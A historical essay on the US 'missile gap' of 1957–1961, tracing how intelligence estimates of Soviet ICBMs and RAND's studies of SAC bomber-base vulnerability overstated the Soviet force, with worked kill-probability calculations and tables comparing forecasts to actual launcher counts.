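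In a June 1959 paper on the Soviet claims, Ed Proctor and Roland Inlow, the head of the CIA's guided missiles branch, accepted as fact that mass production had begun. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter describe the paper in a CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint. Proctor did not readily accept inflated figures, as his division had exposed the error over Bison bomber batches.

In December 1957 the CIA drafters observed that Soviet statements like the TASS announcement had generally rested on actual performance or assured capability, and the August test was real. But a false claim about a test flight risked exposure, while the United States had no comparable way to check a claim about production. The production claim also matched what analysts already expected. Stoertz conceded that Khrushchev's exaggerations "deceived us somewhat".

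### A good rocket and a poor weapon

The missile behind these claims was the one American intelligence called the SS-6. Parkinson and Potter put its weight at about 500,000 pounds and its initial thrust at one million pounds, and describe it as reliable. It remained the main booster of the Soviet space programme, which could prepare one rocket at a time on a single elaborate pad.

A missile force needs many rockets ready at once, and the SS-6 was badly suited to that. Its cryogenic propellants included a gas kept liquid by extreme cold, which boiled away, so crews could not leave the missile fuelled for long. Preparing one for launch could take up to 20 hours, during which it stood on a large, exposed site that bombers could attack. To fire a hundred together, crews would have had to complete a hundred such preparations at the same time without anyone noticing. According to Bird and Bird,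 the SS-6 needed so much supporting equipment that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational location.

American analysts did not at first realise how big the missile was. The December 1957 drafters thought its first stage probably had about 200 metric tons of thrust, less than half the later figure. One deployment they imagined put the 500 missiles on 50 trains, ten to a train, which would have been very hard with the real rocket.

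By August 1958 new evidence suggested a payload of 5,000 pounds instead of 2,000, and therefore a larger missile. In the State Department text, the drafters noted that a missile of either size would cause serious supply and operational problems, and that the heavier payload would make them worse. They concluded that "in the light of this consideration" the payload was probably 2,000 pounds, though 5,000 was possible. This reasoning assumed that Soviet designers had built a missile that was practical to deploy, which was one of the things the drafters were supposed to find out. A year later the agencies put the warhead at 6,000 pounds, which Parkinson and Potter say was right.

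The weight of the Soviet satellites was a clue that the missile force might be small. Orbiting half a ton in 1957 required a very large rocket, which would be awkward to deploy by the hundred. Few people in Washington drew that conclusion, and the Soviet decision to deploy only a handful of SS-6s came to light much later.

### Six tests or eighty

In late July 1958 Dulles told Senator Symington that the Soviet Union had launched six ICBMs, four of which had landed in the target area. Symington returned on 6 August with Thomas Lanphier, his former Air Force assistant, who now worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas ICBM. Lanphier said that there had been many more tests and that people inside the intelligence agencies were keeping them from their own director.

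One source counted about 60 firings over 3,500 miles or more in 1957 and 20 in 1958. The other counted about 45 and 10 for the same years. Symington used the higher figures in his letter to Eisenhower.

These numbers contradicted each other and were hard to reconcile with what the agencies knew of the test range. The CIA believed that Tyura Tam had become ready for limited flight testing only by mid-August 1957. Sixty firings by the end of that year would have meant about 13 a month, but the December drafters thought that even a hurried Soviet programme would build up to three or four a month.

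Dulles had an interagency committee on guided missiles, led by Air Force Colonel Earl McFarland, investigate the claim. It found no hidden tests. The committee suspected that Lanphier's sources had mixed in firings of shorter-range missiles. The Soviets had fired 22 of these from their older range in August 1957 alone. On 26 August Dulles wrote to the Secretary of Defense that Lanphier's analysis did not rest on any reliable intelligence. The letter is preserved with CIA's *Note for Brig. Gen. Corey A. Randall* (1958).

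Lanphier's company stood to gain from a larger American missile programme, but Stoertz thought Lanphier and others like him were sincere. Lanphier and Symington were right, at least, that the CIA's test count did not fit its forecast.

Symington compared the forecast with the Atlas programme, which would have fired about 100 test missiles by the time it had 64 operational ones in 1961. Kaplan reports that in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests to be considered ready. In December 1957 the CIA itself had estimated that the Soviets would make 20 to 50 test flights before they had their first ten missiles. At six flights a year, the Soviets would have reached 20 flights at the end of 1960 and 50 at the end of 1965, yet under the August 1958 estimate they could have 100 operational missiles during 1960.

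Some of the work could overlap, and Soviet commanders might have accepted a less thoroughly tested missile than American commanders would. But series production needed 10 to 14 months to reach its peak, and even lightly protected sites took 9 to 15 months to build. To have 100 missiles in 1960, the Soviets would have had to speed up testing sharply and start building the force before the tests were finished.

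Symington trusted the forecast and concluded that the test count must be wrong. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, on their meeting of 29 August, records his argument that the number of firings was much too low for the estimated growth of the force. Eisenhower thought the information on current Soviet activity was good but the projections from it were doubtful. He reminded Symington of the great error over the Bison and Bear two years earlier, which had led to mistakes in American programmes. Eisenhower had the stronger argument, although his own intelligence agencies' official estimate still supported Symington's premise.

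### Why the estimate changed slowly

A shortage of tests is negative evidence, like the missing Bison tail numbers, and it is hard to know how long to wait before drawing a conclusion from it. A pause after six flights might mean technical trouble or a modest programme. It might also mean that the Soviets had learned what they needed and were preparing to deploy, which is how the Air Force came to read such pauses. Stoertz recalled a similar problem during the Suez crisis of 1956, when Dulles asked his analysts whether the Soviet Union had deployed the shorter-range missiles that Khrushchev was threatening to use. They told him that it probably had, but that they had not been able to find them.

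The form of the estimate also made it hard to disprove. It described what the Soviet Union could build, so a failure to find missiles was only weak evidence against it. The drafters also counted the dates for 100 and 500 missiles from the date of the first ten, so if the missiles did not appear on schedule, they could move the first date and keep the same intervals. In August 1958 they moved the first ten to 1959 and shifted the later dates to match.

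Kaplan writes that over the next several months Dulles and his staff hesitantly concluded that the estimate must be wrong, but had no data for a new one. Stoertz writes that the estimators meant to adjust gradually. They also had no model to consult, since no country had deployed an ICBM force in 1957 or 1958. As American engineers began to build launch sites, the analysts learned how much a force required besides missiles.

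Soviet ICBM testing picked up, but by less than American experts had expected. A panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft counted ten tests by November 1958 and expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When it met again in late August 1959, there had been only 15 more. According to Parkinson and Potter, the panel decided that the pace was "deliberate", which broke with the earlier belief in a crash programme. That belief had made the projection of 500 missiles plausible. The panel now expected only ten deployed missiles in the short term, but it still thought that the Soviet Union could have as many as 400 to 500 by late 1962.

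In November 1959 the agencies formally accepted that the programme was proceeding in an orderly way, and for planning purposes they set 1 January 1960 as the date of the first ten missiles. They did not say in that estimate how many would follow.

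## Studies of a surprise attack on American bomber bases, 1956–1959

While the intelligence agencies argued about how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union would have, analysts at RAND worked out what a force of that size could do to SAC. Their main study was a secret report, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's*, better known as R-290. Albert Wohlstetter, Fred Hoffman and their colleagues finished it in September 1956, almost a year before the first Soviet ICBM test.

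Wohlstetter and Hoffman had already argued in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) that SAC's planned defences would be useless against an ICBM, which would arrive with almost no warning. Their argument started from the weakness of the American bases, at a time when nobody had yet forecast 500 Soviet missiles.

### Twenty-nine soft bases

In 1956 the Strategic Air Command had 29 bomber bases in the United States. A blast pressure of 4 to 10 pounds per square inch could damage or destroy most of what a base needed to operate. One Soviet bomber that got through could destroy 65 aircraft on the ground.

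RAND's team plotted Soviet attacks on maps, allowing for winds, navigation errors and planes that turned back. In the smallest raid, 56 Bear and Bison bombers flew in at night through gaps in the radar cover, most of them alone. They damaged or destroyed 86 percent of SAC's bombers. In a larger raid of 148 aircraft, about two-thirds of them old Tu-4s on one-way flights, the United States lost 95 percent of its aircraft at the bases attacked. The team also tried a cruder attack, in which 300 bombers flew fairly directly to their targets. About 37 percent of SAC's force escaped, but hardly any of those planes were ready to fight.

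The smallest raid used three-quarters of the approximately 75 heavy bombers that the CIA credited to the Soviet Union in 1956, so it did not depend on the inflated forecasts for 1959 and 1960. Three-quarters is a high proportion to have in working order on one night, and American analysts usually assumed that about half could fly. But half the force, about 37 bombers, would still have been more than one for each base.

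The CIA's internal memorandum on the missile gap complained that theorists of the gap "ascribe perfection to the Russians and imperfection to ourselves". The charge is only partly fair to R-290. The planners allowed for mechanical failures and bombing errors, and they gave American fighters several times the success rate they had achieved in a recent exercise. But the raid would work only if Soviet crews knew where the radar gaps were and flew thousands of miles on a tight schedule without anyone noticing. RAND did not think an attack was imminent.

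### An attack by 250 missiles

By 1961, SAC was supposed to have spread to about 55 bases, with a third of its bombers able to leave within 15 minutes. RAND calculated what would happen if 250 ICBMs attacked this force, each with a one-megaton warhead and a CEP of five nautical miles. Somewhat fewer than half of the missiles would launch and fly successfully, and each one that arrived would have about a 40 percent chance of damaging the aircraft parked at its target. The attack would damage or destroy about 70 percent of SAC's bombers and tankers.

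The 40 percent comes from the same bell-curve formula as the earlier examples. A one-megaton explosion in the air disables an unprotected bomber within about 26,000 feet, or 4.3 nautical miles. That is 0.86 times the CEP, so the formula gives 1 − 2^(−0.86²), or 0.40. If half of the missiles work, each missile's chance of success, p, is about 0.2. With four or five missiles for each base, the assurance formula gives 64 percent. RAND's slightly higher result accounted for the bases' size, since aircraft parked across a wide area are easier to hit than a single point.

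The first American ICBMs would be even easier to destroy. SAC planned to have 120 by 1961. If it put them in three unsheltered complexes, 24 Soviet missiles could destroy 80 percent of them.

RAND refused to count on warning to save the bomber force. Spies or intercepted messages might reveal preparations, but the signs would be ambiguous: "We can state, unequivocally, that they will be equivocal." Radar might give 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack, but the Soviet Union could shorten that by jamming the radar or firing on low trajectories. Even with 15 minutes, a president would be unlikely to start a nuclear war because of an uncertain radar signal.

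RAND concluded that a large but unprotected force would invite attack, because the Soviet Union could win only by striking first.

### What $3.4 billion could buy

R-290 recommended some fifty measures, at a cost of $3.4 billion over six years, about 5 percent of what the United States planned to spend on SAC and its defence. The measures included moving bomber units inland, extending the radar line to the south, preparing spare airfields, and installing an alarm to alert every base as soon as a bomb exploded at any of them.

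Concrete shelters were the largest expense. One that could protect a B-52 against a blast pressure of 200 psi would cost about $1.6 million. RAND calculated that the Soviet Union would need 16,800 of the early missiles to destroy 80 percent of a sheltered force, compared with 250 for an unsheltered one. Shelters made such a large difference because the missile was inaccurate. A blast of only a few psi would disable a bomber in the open, and most misses would be close enough for that, but a 200-psi shelter would fail only if the warhead landed very near it.

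The same money would buy 90 more B-52s and 60 more tankers, which would add just six bases to the 55 that an attacker had to hit. RAND ran both forces through an attack by 250 ICBMs and 300 Bears, followed by more bombers. The protected force could then destroy 85 percent of the Soviet urban targets on RAND's list, compared with at most 8 percent for the enlarged force if none of its aircraft were on alert.

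RAND said that matching the Soviet Union plane for plane was, strictly speaking, "irrelevant to the problem of deterrence". It took no position on how many bombers the United States should have.

### The year of greatest danger

In the chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, Kaplan describes a forecast that a special Air Force panel gave to General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, on 30 September 1957. The panel predicted that by 1963 the Soviet Union could aim three missiles at each SAC base and missile site. The damage would be so great that Soviet leaders might think they could start a general war with very little risk of major retaliation.

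Firing three missiles at each of 55 bases would take 165 missiles, not counting any for the missile sites. With RAND's early Soviet missile, three shots would have only a 49 percent chance of destroying a base. If a single missile's chance rose to one half, three would have an 88 percent chance. For the panel's forecast to come true, the Soviet Union would therefore have to improve its missiles considerably as well as build them in large numbers.

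Five weeks later, on 7 November, the National Security Council received the Gaither report. H. Rowan Gaither, who sat on RAND's board, chaired the panel that wrote it. According to the State Department's history, the report grew out of a study of civilian shelters and involved more than ninety people. Gaither had briefed Eisenhower three days earlier. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records Gaither saying that the group had concentrated on deterrence and had found the country's active defences "almost insignificant".

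The panel's report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (printed by the Joint Committee on Defense Production in 1976), warned that the threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960, when SAC could be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet ICBMs. Kaplan, speaking from memory at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, gave the year of maximum danger as 1961.

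Many of the recommendations resembled RAND's. The panel wanted up to 500 bombers to be able to take off within the available warning time, and it wanted SAC to disperse its aircraft and build shelters that could withstand blast pressures of 100 to 200 psi. It also called for raising the planned number of ICBMs from 80 to 600 and of intermediate-range missiles from 60 to 240. The measures it ranked highest would cost about $19 billion over five years. A further $25 billion or so would go mainly to fallout shelters for civilians.

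The panel wanted the additional missiles partly to match the early Soviet ICBM force it expected, although R-290 had rejected matching as a basis for deterrence. More missiles could strengthen the retaliatory force if they stood in hardened sites, but even a small attack would destroy many of them on soft sites, as RAND's example of 24 Soviet missiles showed.

R-290 studied a missile attack in 1961, the Air Force panel focused on 1963, and the Gaither panel saw a critical threat by 1959 or early 1960. All three accepted that SAC's bases were vulnerable to ICBMs, and they mostly differed on when the Soviet Union would have enough good missiles to attack them. Sputnik, launched a month before the Gaither report, had made an early date seem more likely.

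### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

In May 1958 Wohlstetter gave a talk on SAC's vulnerability at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. The editor of its journal, *Foreign Affairs*, asked for an article, and "The Delicate Balance of Terror" appeared there in January 1959. It brought R-290's argument, without the secret numbers, to people outside the government. Kaplan writes that most of its readers, whatever else they disagreed about, had assumed that the United States could retaliate after a Soviet attack.

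Wohlstetter repeated his objection that matching weapons "misconstrues the nature of the technological race", but not everyone who liked the article accepted that objection. In February 1959 *Air Force Magazine* endorsed his argument for protecting bombers so that they could survive a first blow, but tied it to the growing number of Soviet weapons and used it to argue for more bombers, concluding that American strength must be "overwhelming".

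Kaplan thinks that Wohlstetter was closer to the missile-gap alarmists than he was willing to admit. Both relied on the same pessimistic intelligence, and both assumed that Soviet leaders would probably threaten an attack once they had the means. But Wohlstetter had a point about totals, which a calculation can test. The table uses RAND's 55 bases and a p of 0.2, with every missile on a launcher and the missiles spread as evenly as possible across the bases.

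| Soviet missiles | Where the number comes from | Bases hit, on average | Bases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | high case in R-290 | 48 | 7 |
| 250 | low case in R-290 | 35 | 20 |
| 150 | lowest figure in later RAND tests | 25 | 30 |
| 50 | Army and Navy forecast for mid-1961 | 10 | 45 |
| 4 | true number in mid-1961 | fewer than 1 | 54 |

Wohlstetter was right that the gap between the two totals was the wrong thing to measure, because this calculation does not depend on the number of American missiles. An attack by 250 missiles would hit about 35 bases whether the United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union or fewer. If the Soviet Union had four missiles and the United States had none, the Soviet Union would have a lead but almost no ability to destroy SAC on the ground.

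The absolute number of Soviet missiles still matters a great deal. Hitting half of the bases takes about 170 missiles if each has a 20 percent chance of hitting its target, and about 80 if the chance is 40 percent. The argument in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" did not depend on a missile gap, but its warning about missiles in the early 1960s depended on a Soviet force dozens of times larger than the real one.

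### Testing the wrong range

RAND knew that its numbers for Soviet forces were uncertain, so it used sensitivity analysis, changing the doubtful assumptions in its calculations to see whether the conclusions held.

In R-290's high case, the Soviet Union attacked with 500 ICBMs and 500 Bear and Bison bombers, and SAC then had to destroy 85 percent of 270 urban targets. The low case assumed 250 ICBMs, 300 Bears and Soviet air defences half as effective, and SAC had to destroy only 40 percent of the targets. RAND compared the cost of reaching each goal by different methods and found its own mix of measures the cheapest in both cases. It called its results "comparatively insensitive" to the uncertainties.

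The low case looked cautious. RAND said it had generally assumed smaller Soviet forces than the intelligence estimates allowed. It also pointed out that past estimates had understated Soviet progress on nuclear weapons. An analyst who knew that record would worry more about setting the upper limit too low than about setting the lower limit too high.

Later studies had the same problem. According to Kaplan, RAND's strategists had read only estimates that the Soviets would have about 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s, so they thought it more than reasonable to test attacks with 150 or 250. They did not know that some agencies came to expect only about 50. After 1958 the CIA stopped giving National Intelligence Estimates to contractors, including RAND, just before the forecasts began to fall and the Army and Navy began to add lower figures in footnotes. RAND's remaining sources were the Air Force,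 whose estimates were higher than other agencies', and SAC, which thought even the Air Force's estimates were too low.

A sensitivity test shows only that a conclusion holds for the values tested. In the table, 150, 250 and 500 missiles all do severe damage to SAC, so an analyst who tests only those three will find that the exact number hardly affects the conclusion. With 50 missiles, however, more than four-fifths of the bases survive. Testing more values between 150 and 500 could not have revealed this, and each test would have made the analysts more confident.

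RAND's bomber figures were also too high. Its lowest case for the early 1960s included 300 Bear bombers, about three times as many as the Soviet Union had in service in that decade.

The lower limit of 150 or 250 was the official forecast of 500 divided by roughly two or three. That forecast was mostly a judgment about what the Soviet Union could build if it wanted a large force quickly. If Soviet leaders did not want one, the true number could be almost anything down to zero. Dividing by two or three is sensible for a count that might be off by that much, but it does not allow for this possibility.

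RAND would have done better to ask for the smallest number of Soviet missiles consistent with the evidence. At the end of 1959 that number was very small, because the agencies had searched for deployed ICBMs and found none. RAND could also have calculated the number at which its conclusion changed, then looked for evidence that the Soviet Union would reach it. Neither test required the secret Army and Navy figures, although analysts who did not know how little evidence there was had less reason to try them.

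Better access might not have changed many minds. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND, told The Real News that his colleagues assumed the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. The Army and Navy estimated that it had "a few", which Ellsberg recalled the Air Force considered almost treasonable. Some analysts in the intelligence agencies also resisted low numbers because of what they implied. Kaplan said at the JFK Library that 40 or 50 missiles could not have threatened a first strike, which almost everyone believed was the Soviet aim.

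### What was worth fixing at any count

The errors about Soviet forces do not make R-290 a bad study. SAC's bases were in fact few and unhardened, and the raid by 56 bombers would have been dangerous even if the Soviet Union had never built an ICBM. RAND also expected that efforts to protect the bombers would bring no substantial improvement until three years after a decision, so the government had to act on a forecast or risk acting too late.

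RAND had designed the programme so that the government had to commit only about $60 million in the first year, mostly for research, testing and other work that took a long time. The government could cancel much of the rest if the Soviet missiles failed to appear. Paying 5 percent more to keep a force that cost nearly $70 billion from being destroyed on the ground was reasonable insurance in 1956.

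However, not all of the programme was worthwhile under every count of Soviet forces. Better warning, faster reaction and spare airfields, which made up about $1.7 billion of the cost, would help against bombers. Most of the other $1.7 billion was for aircraft shelters, which RAND wrote it would not recommend if there were no ballistic missile threat. Against four Soviet missiles, the shelters would have saved less than one base at very high cost.

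The Air Force eventually adopted dispersal and alert measures but refused to build the shelters. Officers objected that shelters might cost $10 billion or more and might not protect the bombers from radiation. Kaplan thinks the officers also opposed shelters because building them would have weakened the case for dispersal and airborne alert, which helped the Air Force ask for more and newer bombers.

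## The 1960 missile count and the first-strike calculation behind it

RAND's analysts took the number of Soviet missiles from intelligence estimates and calculated what those missiles could do to SAC. In the winter of 1959–60, the intelligence agencies made the same kind of calculation and used it to help estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union would have.

NIE 11-8-59, the CIA estimate of 9 February 1960, forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launcher by mid-1961. It was mainly the work of Ed Proctor, whose staff had exposed the error over batches of Bison bombers. Earlier estimates had given dates by which the Soviet Union could have 100 or 500 missiles. Proctor's gave the number it would probably have, and counted missiles on launcher instead of missiles built. Both changes made the forecast more useful, but the probable number depended on Soviet intentions,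 and NIE 11-8-59 acknowledged that there was no direct intelligence of Soviet intentions or plans for these forces.

The estimate's foreword calls the judgment of the Soviet force goal its "critical feature." That judgment was based partly on a calculation of how many missiles the Soviet Union would need for various purposes. The analysts had to assume how good Soviet planners expected their missile to become and what American forces those planners expected to face, and the result was especially sensitive to both assumptions.

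### How many missiles a first strike would need

The calculation in Annex A begins with a list of fixed American installations that could retaliate at once and lay beyond the reach of shorter-range Soviet missiles. The list projected for mid-1961 included 63 SAC air bases, 21 ICBM sites, ten naval bases and four command posts. Nine of the ICBM sites would be soft, nine partly hardened and three fully hardened.

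For each type of target, the analysts calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need on launcher per target to have a given assurance of severe damage. At an air base, severe damage meant the parked aircraft would have to go to a depot for repair. They multiplied the missiles needed per target by the number of targets of that type, then added up the results for all types. About a quarter of the missiles would be out of service at any time, so the whole force had to be larger than the number on launcher. Factories would have to build another 15 to 20 percent for testing, training and wear.

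Nobody in Washington knew how accurate or reliable the Soviet missile was, so the drafters did the calculation twice, once for a "best" missile with the most favourable values that the evidence allowed and once for a "worst" missile with the least favourable. They stressed that neither matched their actual estimate.

| Mid-1961 | "Best" missile | "Worst" missile |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (CEP) | 2.2 nautical miles | 3.7 nautical miles |
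| Reliability on the launcher | 85% | 85% |
| Reliability in flight | 80% | 62% |
| Launchers needed for 90% assurance against air bases, soft ICBM sites and command posts | 225 | 470 |
| Launchers needed for 90% assurance against every target on the list | 480 | 1,340 |

The full list has only 22 more targets than the first set, but the Soviet Union would need more than twice as many launchers to attack it. It would need about 12 extra missiles for each added target if it had the best missile, and about 40 if it had the worst. Most of the added targets were hardened or partly hardened, so a miss that would wreck an air base might leave them working.

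The drafters also calculated the missiles needed for a less demanding attack, which left out the naval bases and required only 50 percent assurance against hardened sites and 70 percent against everything else. It would have taken 230 of the best missiles or 500 of the worst, almost the same numbers as for the attack on soft targets alone.

The American building programme would raise these requirements steeply. By mid-1963 the United States planned to have 90 fully hardened ICBM sites, and the Soviet Union would need 1,630 of the best missiles or 4,300 of the worst to attack every target, even though the drafters expected Soviet accuracy to improve a good deal by then. More American submarines and airborne bombers, which no ICBM could target, would also be in service. But in 1960 the Soviet Union could hardly have enough missiles ready. The drafters concluded that 1961 would be its "most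 favorable opportunity" to gain a decided advantage.

The year 1961 therefore came from comparing the Soviet build-up that the agencies had assumed with the American construction schedule, which they knew. A different assumption about the Soviet build-up could move the date or remove it.

### One factory or two

The numbers 140 and 200 came from production schedules. The drafters assumed that one large assembly plant was already making three ICBMs a month for tests and would reach 15 a month within a year. They also assumed that construction crews would work up to finishing nine launchers a month. By mid-1961 the plant would have built 230 missiles. Operational units would hold 175 of them, with 140 on launchers.

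A second plant, starting deliveries six to nine months after the first, would raise the total to 350 missiles built and 200 on launchers. Army and Navy intelligence favoured the low end of the range. The State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force favoured the high end, because they thought Soviet planners would consider the advantages worth the extra effort.

The drafters made no allowance for serious breakdowns or bottlenecks, although they acknowledged that such delays are usual. Even the bottom of their range was therefore what a vigorous programme would produce if nothing went badly wrong. The estimates also depended on the start date. If the first ten missiles had been ready three months earlier than assumed, the Soviet Union could have had another 25 to 50 on launchers by mid-1961.

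The main obstacle for the Soviet Union was building the launch sites and training the crews, rather than paying for the programme. The programme would cost less than one percent of Soviet national output a year, and the missiles themselves accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the cost of setting up the force. To have 200 launchers by mid-1961, the Soviet Union would need as many as 100 under construction at once in late 1960. The agencies had not identified any operational sites when they approved the estimate.

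The estimate of Bison production had started from a known factory at Fili, but for the ICBM, analysts had to assume the number of plants as well as each plant's rate of production.

### A "deliberate" pace

The drafters assumed one or two plants rather than five, largely because they no longer believed in a crash programme after the Hyland panel judged the pace of testing to be "deliberate" in August 1959. CIA's *Report of DCI Ad Hoc Panel on Status of the Soviet ICBM* (1959) lists the panel's members, several of whom ran American missile programmes. Major General John Medaris headed the Army's ballistic missile agency, Rear Admiral William Raborn was developing the Polaris submarine missile for the Navy, and Major General Osmond Ritland came from the Air Force's ballistic missile division.

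Dulles forwarded the panel's report to Eisenhower as useful reading before the president's talks with Khrushchev (*Memorandum From Allen Dulles to Eisenhower*). The panel asked whether some of the supposed ICBM tests might be part of the space programme, and whether American intelligence could detect preparations for an operational force. Its conclusions about deployment were weaker. It had no doubt that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6, because the tests were continuing and there was no sign of a second model. It picked Polyarnyy Ural in northern Russia, where construction resembled the work at the test range, as a likely first site. Soviet crews abandoned that site during 1959, for reasons still unclear when the CIA wrote its history of the affair.

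In that history, which Bird and Bird reprint, Parkinson and Potter say the main flaw of NIE 11-8-59 was ignorance of a Soviet decision to limit deployment of the SS-6. They are fairly forgiving, since the strongest evidence available, continued testing, pointed the other way. Still, the agencies could have avoided part of the mistake. A deliberate pace could mean that the Soviets planned a moderate force, but it could also mean that they were testing the rocket, launching satellites with it and waiting for a better weapon. The agencies used the panel's finding to lower the top of their range but did not consider what it implied about the bottom.

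### From requirement to forecast

An advance copy of the CIA conclusions shows that the drafters did not simply calculate how many missiles a first strike needed and use that number as their forecast. The advance copy used the missile performance figures of November 1959 and put the number needed against SAC's air bases and soft ICBM sites at 400 to 500 on launcher. The final version also took account of a January 1960 revision of those figures and gave a range of 225 to 470. The forecast was 140 to 200 in both versions.

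If the drafters had derived the forecast from the requirement, the forecast should have changed when the requirement did. More probably, they took the numbers from the production schedules and used the requirement calculation as a reason to believe that Soviet leaders would want that many missiles.

The revision made the forecast look more dangerous without adding any missiles to it. In the advance copy, 200 missiles were at most half of what an attack on SAC required, and the drafters wrote that Soviet planners would not regard even 400 to 500 as "decisive military superiority". In the final version, 200 was close to the number an attack would require with the best missile. In its conclusions, the CIA now warned that by 1961 the Soviet force would present "an extremely dangerous threat to SAC bomber bases". The drafters also removed a statement that every agency thought more than 200 missiles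 unlikely.

The argument that connected Soviet aims to the threat had four steps:

1. The drafters reasoned from Soviet doctrine that Soviet leaders would want to be able to destroy American nuclear forces before launch, or at least to weaken an American attack as much as possible.
2. They calculated how many missiles this would take.
3. They judged that the Soviet programme was probably meant to provide a "substantial deterrent and pre-emptive attack capability", and that the output of one or two plants would be enough for this.
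4. They found that such a force could do severe damage to SAC in 1961.

If an analyst assumes that the Soviet Union wants to attack SAC's bases and credits it with a force suited to doing so, that force will threaten SAC's bases, so the fourth step is not evidence for the first. The argument could still have been correct, but only if the assumption about Soviet aims had independent support. The drafters supported it mostly with a reading of Marxist theory, arguing that Soviet leaders would consider it a doctrinal error to pass up the military advantage that ICBMs offered.

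Major General James Walsh, the head of Air Force intelligence, carried this reasoning furthest. In a dissent printed with the advance copy, he described a force that could severely damage SAC's bases with fairly high assurance, and American ICBM sites with somewhat less assurance. He thought the Soviet Union would give high priority to building this force and could do so with 185 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 and 385 by mid-1962. His estimate required relatively few missiles because he rated the Soviet missile as more accurate and reliable than the other agencies did.

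Walsh expected Soviet leaders to go further. He thought they might worry that they had miscalculated what it took to deter the United States, or that the West would strike first, and so would aim for decisive superiority, with 640 missiles on launcher by mid-1963 and 880 by mid-1964. This argument could equally have justified twice as many missiles, because a government can worry that it has miscalculated however many missiles it has.

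The other agencies were more careful, and in one respect the calculation of how many missiles the Soviets would need for a first strike kept their forecast down. They considered a Soviet force of 480 missiles by mid-1961 but rejected it because they saw no sign of the crash programme it would require, and because the United States could cancel much of its value by keeping bombers in the air continuously or hardening its missile sites faster.

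The same reasoning could have applied to smaller forces. According to the annex, 50 missiles on launcher would give at least 70 percent assurance of exploding one over each of the 25 largest American urban areas. These areas held about 35 percent of the population and about 60 percent of defence manufacturing. A Soviet government that mainly wanted to deter an American attack could have stopped at 50.

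It might not have needed even that many. The drafters thought Soviet leaders probably already regarded their existing forces, mostly bombers, as able to devastate American cities. They also thought Soviet leaders considered the United States largely deterred. On those assumptions, it was sensible to build a handful of clumsy first-generation missiles and wait a few years for better ones. The agencies' own estimate contained the basis for this argument, but no agency's number in the 1960 forecast was close to that low.

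### What 200 missiles could do, and what four could

The estimate included the probability of severe damage at each SAC base under its missile forecast. With 200 missiles on launchers, the probability would be 95 percent for the best missile and 70 percent for the worst. With 140, it would be 85 percent for the best and 55 percent for the worst.

The probability that a single missile destroys its target, p, is not stated, but it can be calculated from the assurance formula. Spreading 200 missiles over 63 bases gives about 3.17 missiles per base. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^3.17 = 0.95 gives a p of about 0.61 for the best missile, and replacing 0.95 with 0.70 gives about 0.32 for the worst. The figures for 140 missiles give 0.57 and 0.30, which is close enough given that the percentages were rounded.

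These values are not in the estimate, but they fit the rest of it well. The best missile works 68 percent of the time, after allowing for failures on the launcher and in flight, so a p of 0.61 means that about 90 percent of working missiles land close enough to destroy the target. For the worst missile, the share is about 60 percent. With the accuracy figures in the annex, both shares correspond to a destructive radius of roughly four nautical miles. The formula also nearly reproduces the number of missiles required against the 76 soft targets. It gives 456 of the worst missiles, or six per target, compared with 470 in the estimate, and 228 of the best, or three per target, compared with 225.

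The table uses the same values of p to calculate what smaller forces could have done, assuming complete surprise and missiles spread evenly over the 63 bases.

| Missiles on launcher, mid-1961 | Bases hit by the "best" missile | Bases hit by the "worst" missile | Bases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (top of the forecast) | 60 | 44 | 3 to 19 |
| 140 (bottom of the forecast) | 54 | 35 | 9 to 28 |
| 50 (enough to attack 25 cities) | 30 | 16 | 33 to 47 |
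| 4 (true number) | 2 | 1 | 61 or 62 |

Four missiles would have hit an average of 1.3 bases at worst and 2.4 at best, so an attack in mid-1961 would most likely have hit between one and three of the 63 bases. Even if all four missiles had worked perfectly, they could not have hit more than four.

Within the agencies' range of missile counts, uncertainty about accuracy and reliability mattered more than the disagreement over whether the Soviet Union had one assembly plant or two. An attack with 140 of the best missiles leaves nine bases, while an attack with 200 of the worst leaves 19. With only four missiles, none of these differences would have mattered much to SAC.

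The drafters distinguished bases hit from bombers destroyed. Even with perfect timing and complete surprise, they wrote, the Soviet Union would have to expect retaliation from any bombers in the air, from some of the aircraft carriers and missile submarines at sea, and from whatever survived the first salvo. If a third of the bombers left on warning, about 37 percent of the whole force would survive an attack by 200 of the best missiles, compared with 5 percent if all were still on the ground.

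They also pointed out that Soviet leaders could not count on surprise. Any hint of an attack would put SAC on a higher alert, so American forces would almost certainly be less vulnerable during a crisis than they normally were. This mattered because a government is most likely to consider a first strike in a crisis, when a Soviet strike would have been least likely to succeed.

The conclusions included these qualifications, and the warning about SAC's bases referred back to them. Other officials then used the warning in their own work. A mid-1960 Executive Office of the President paper on threats to the United States repeats almost word for word that the Soviet force would be extremely dangerous to SAC's bases by 1961.

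### The forecast and the later count

The comparison that Bird and Bird reprint covers four years of the forecast, not just mid-1961.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The error was largest in mid-1961, which the agencies had considered the most dangerous year. They expected the force to grow at least fourfold in the year to mid-1961, but it did not grow. By mid-1963, when the Soviet Union was deploying newer missiles, the agreed forecast was four to five times too high. The Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was within the agreed range, so its dissent mainly affected the later years. Its forecast for mid-1963 was seven times too high.

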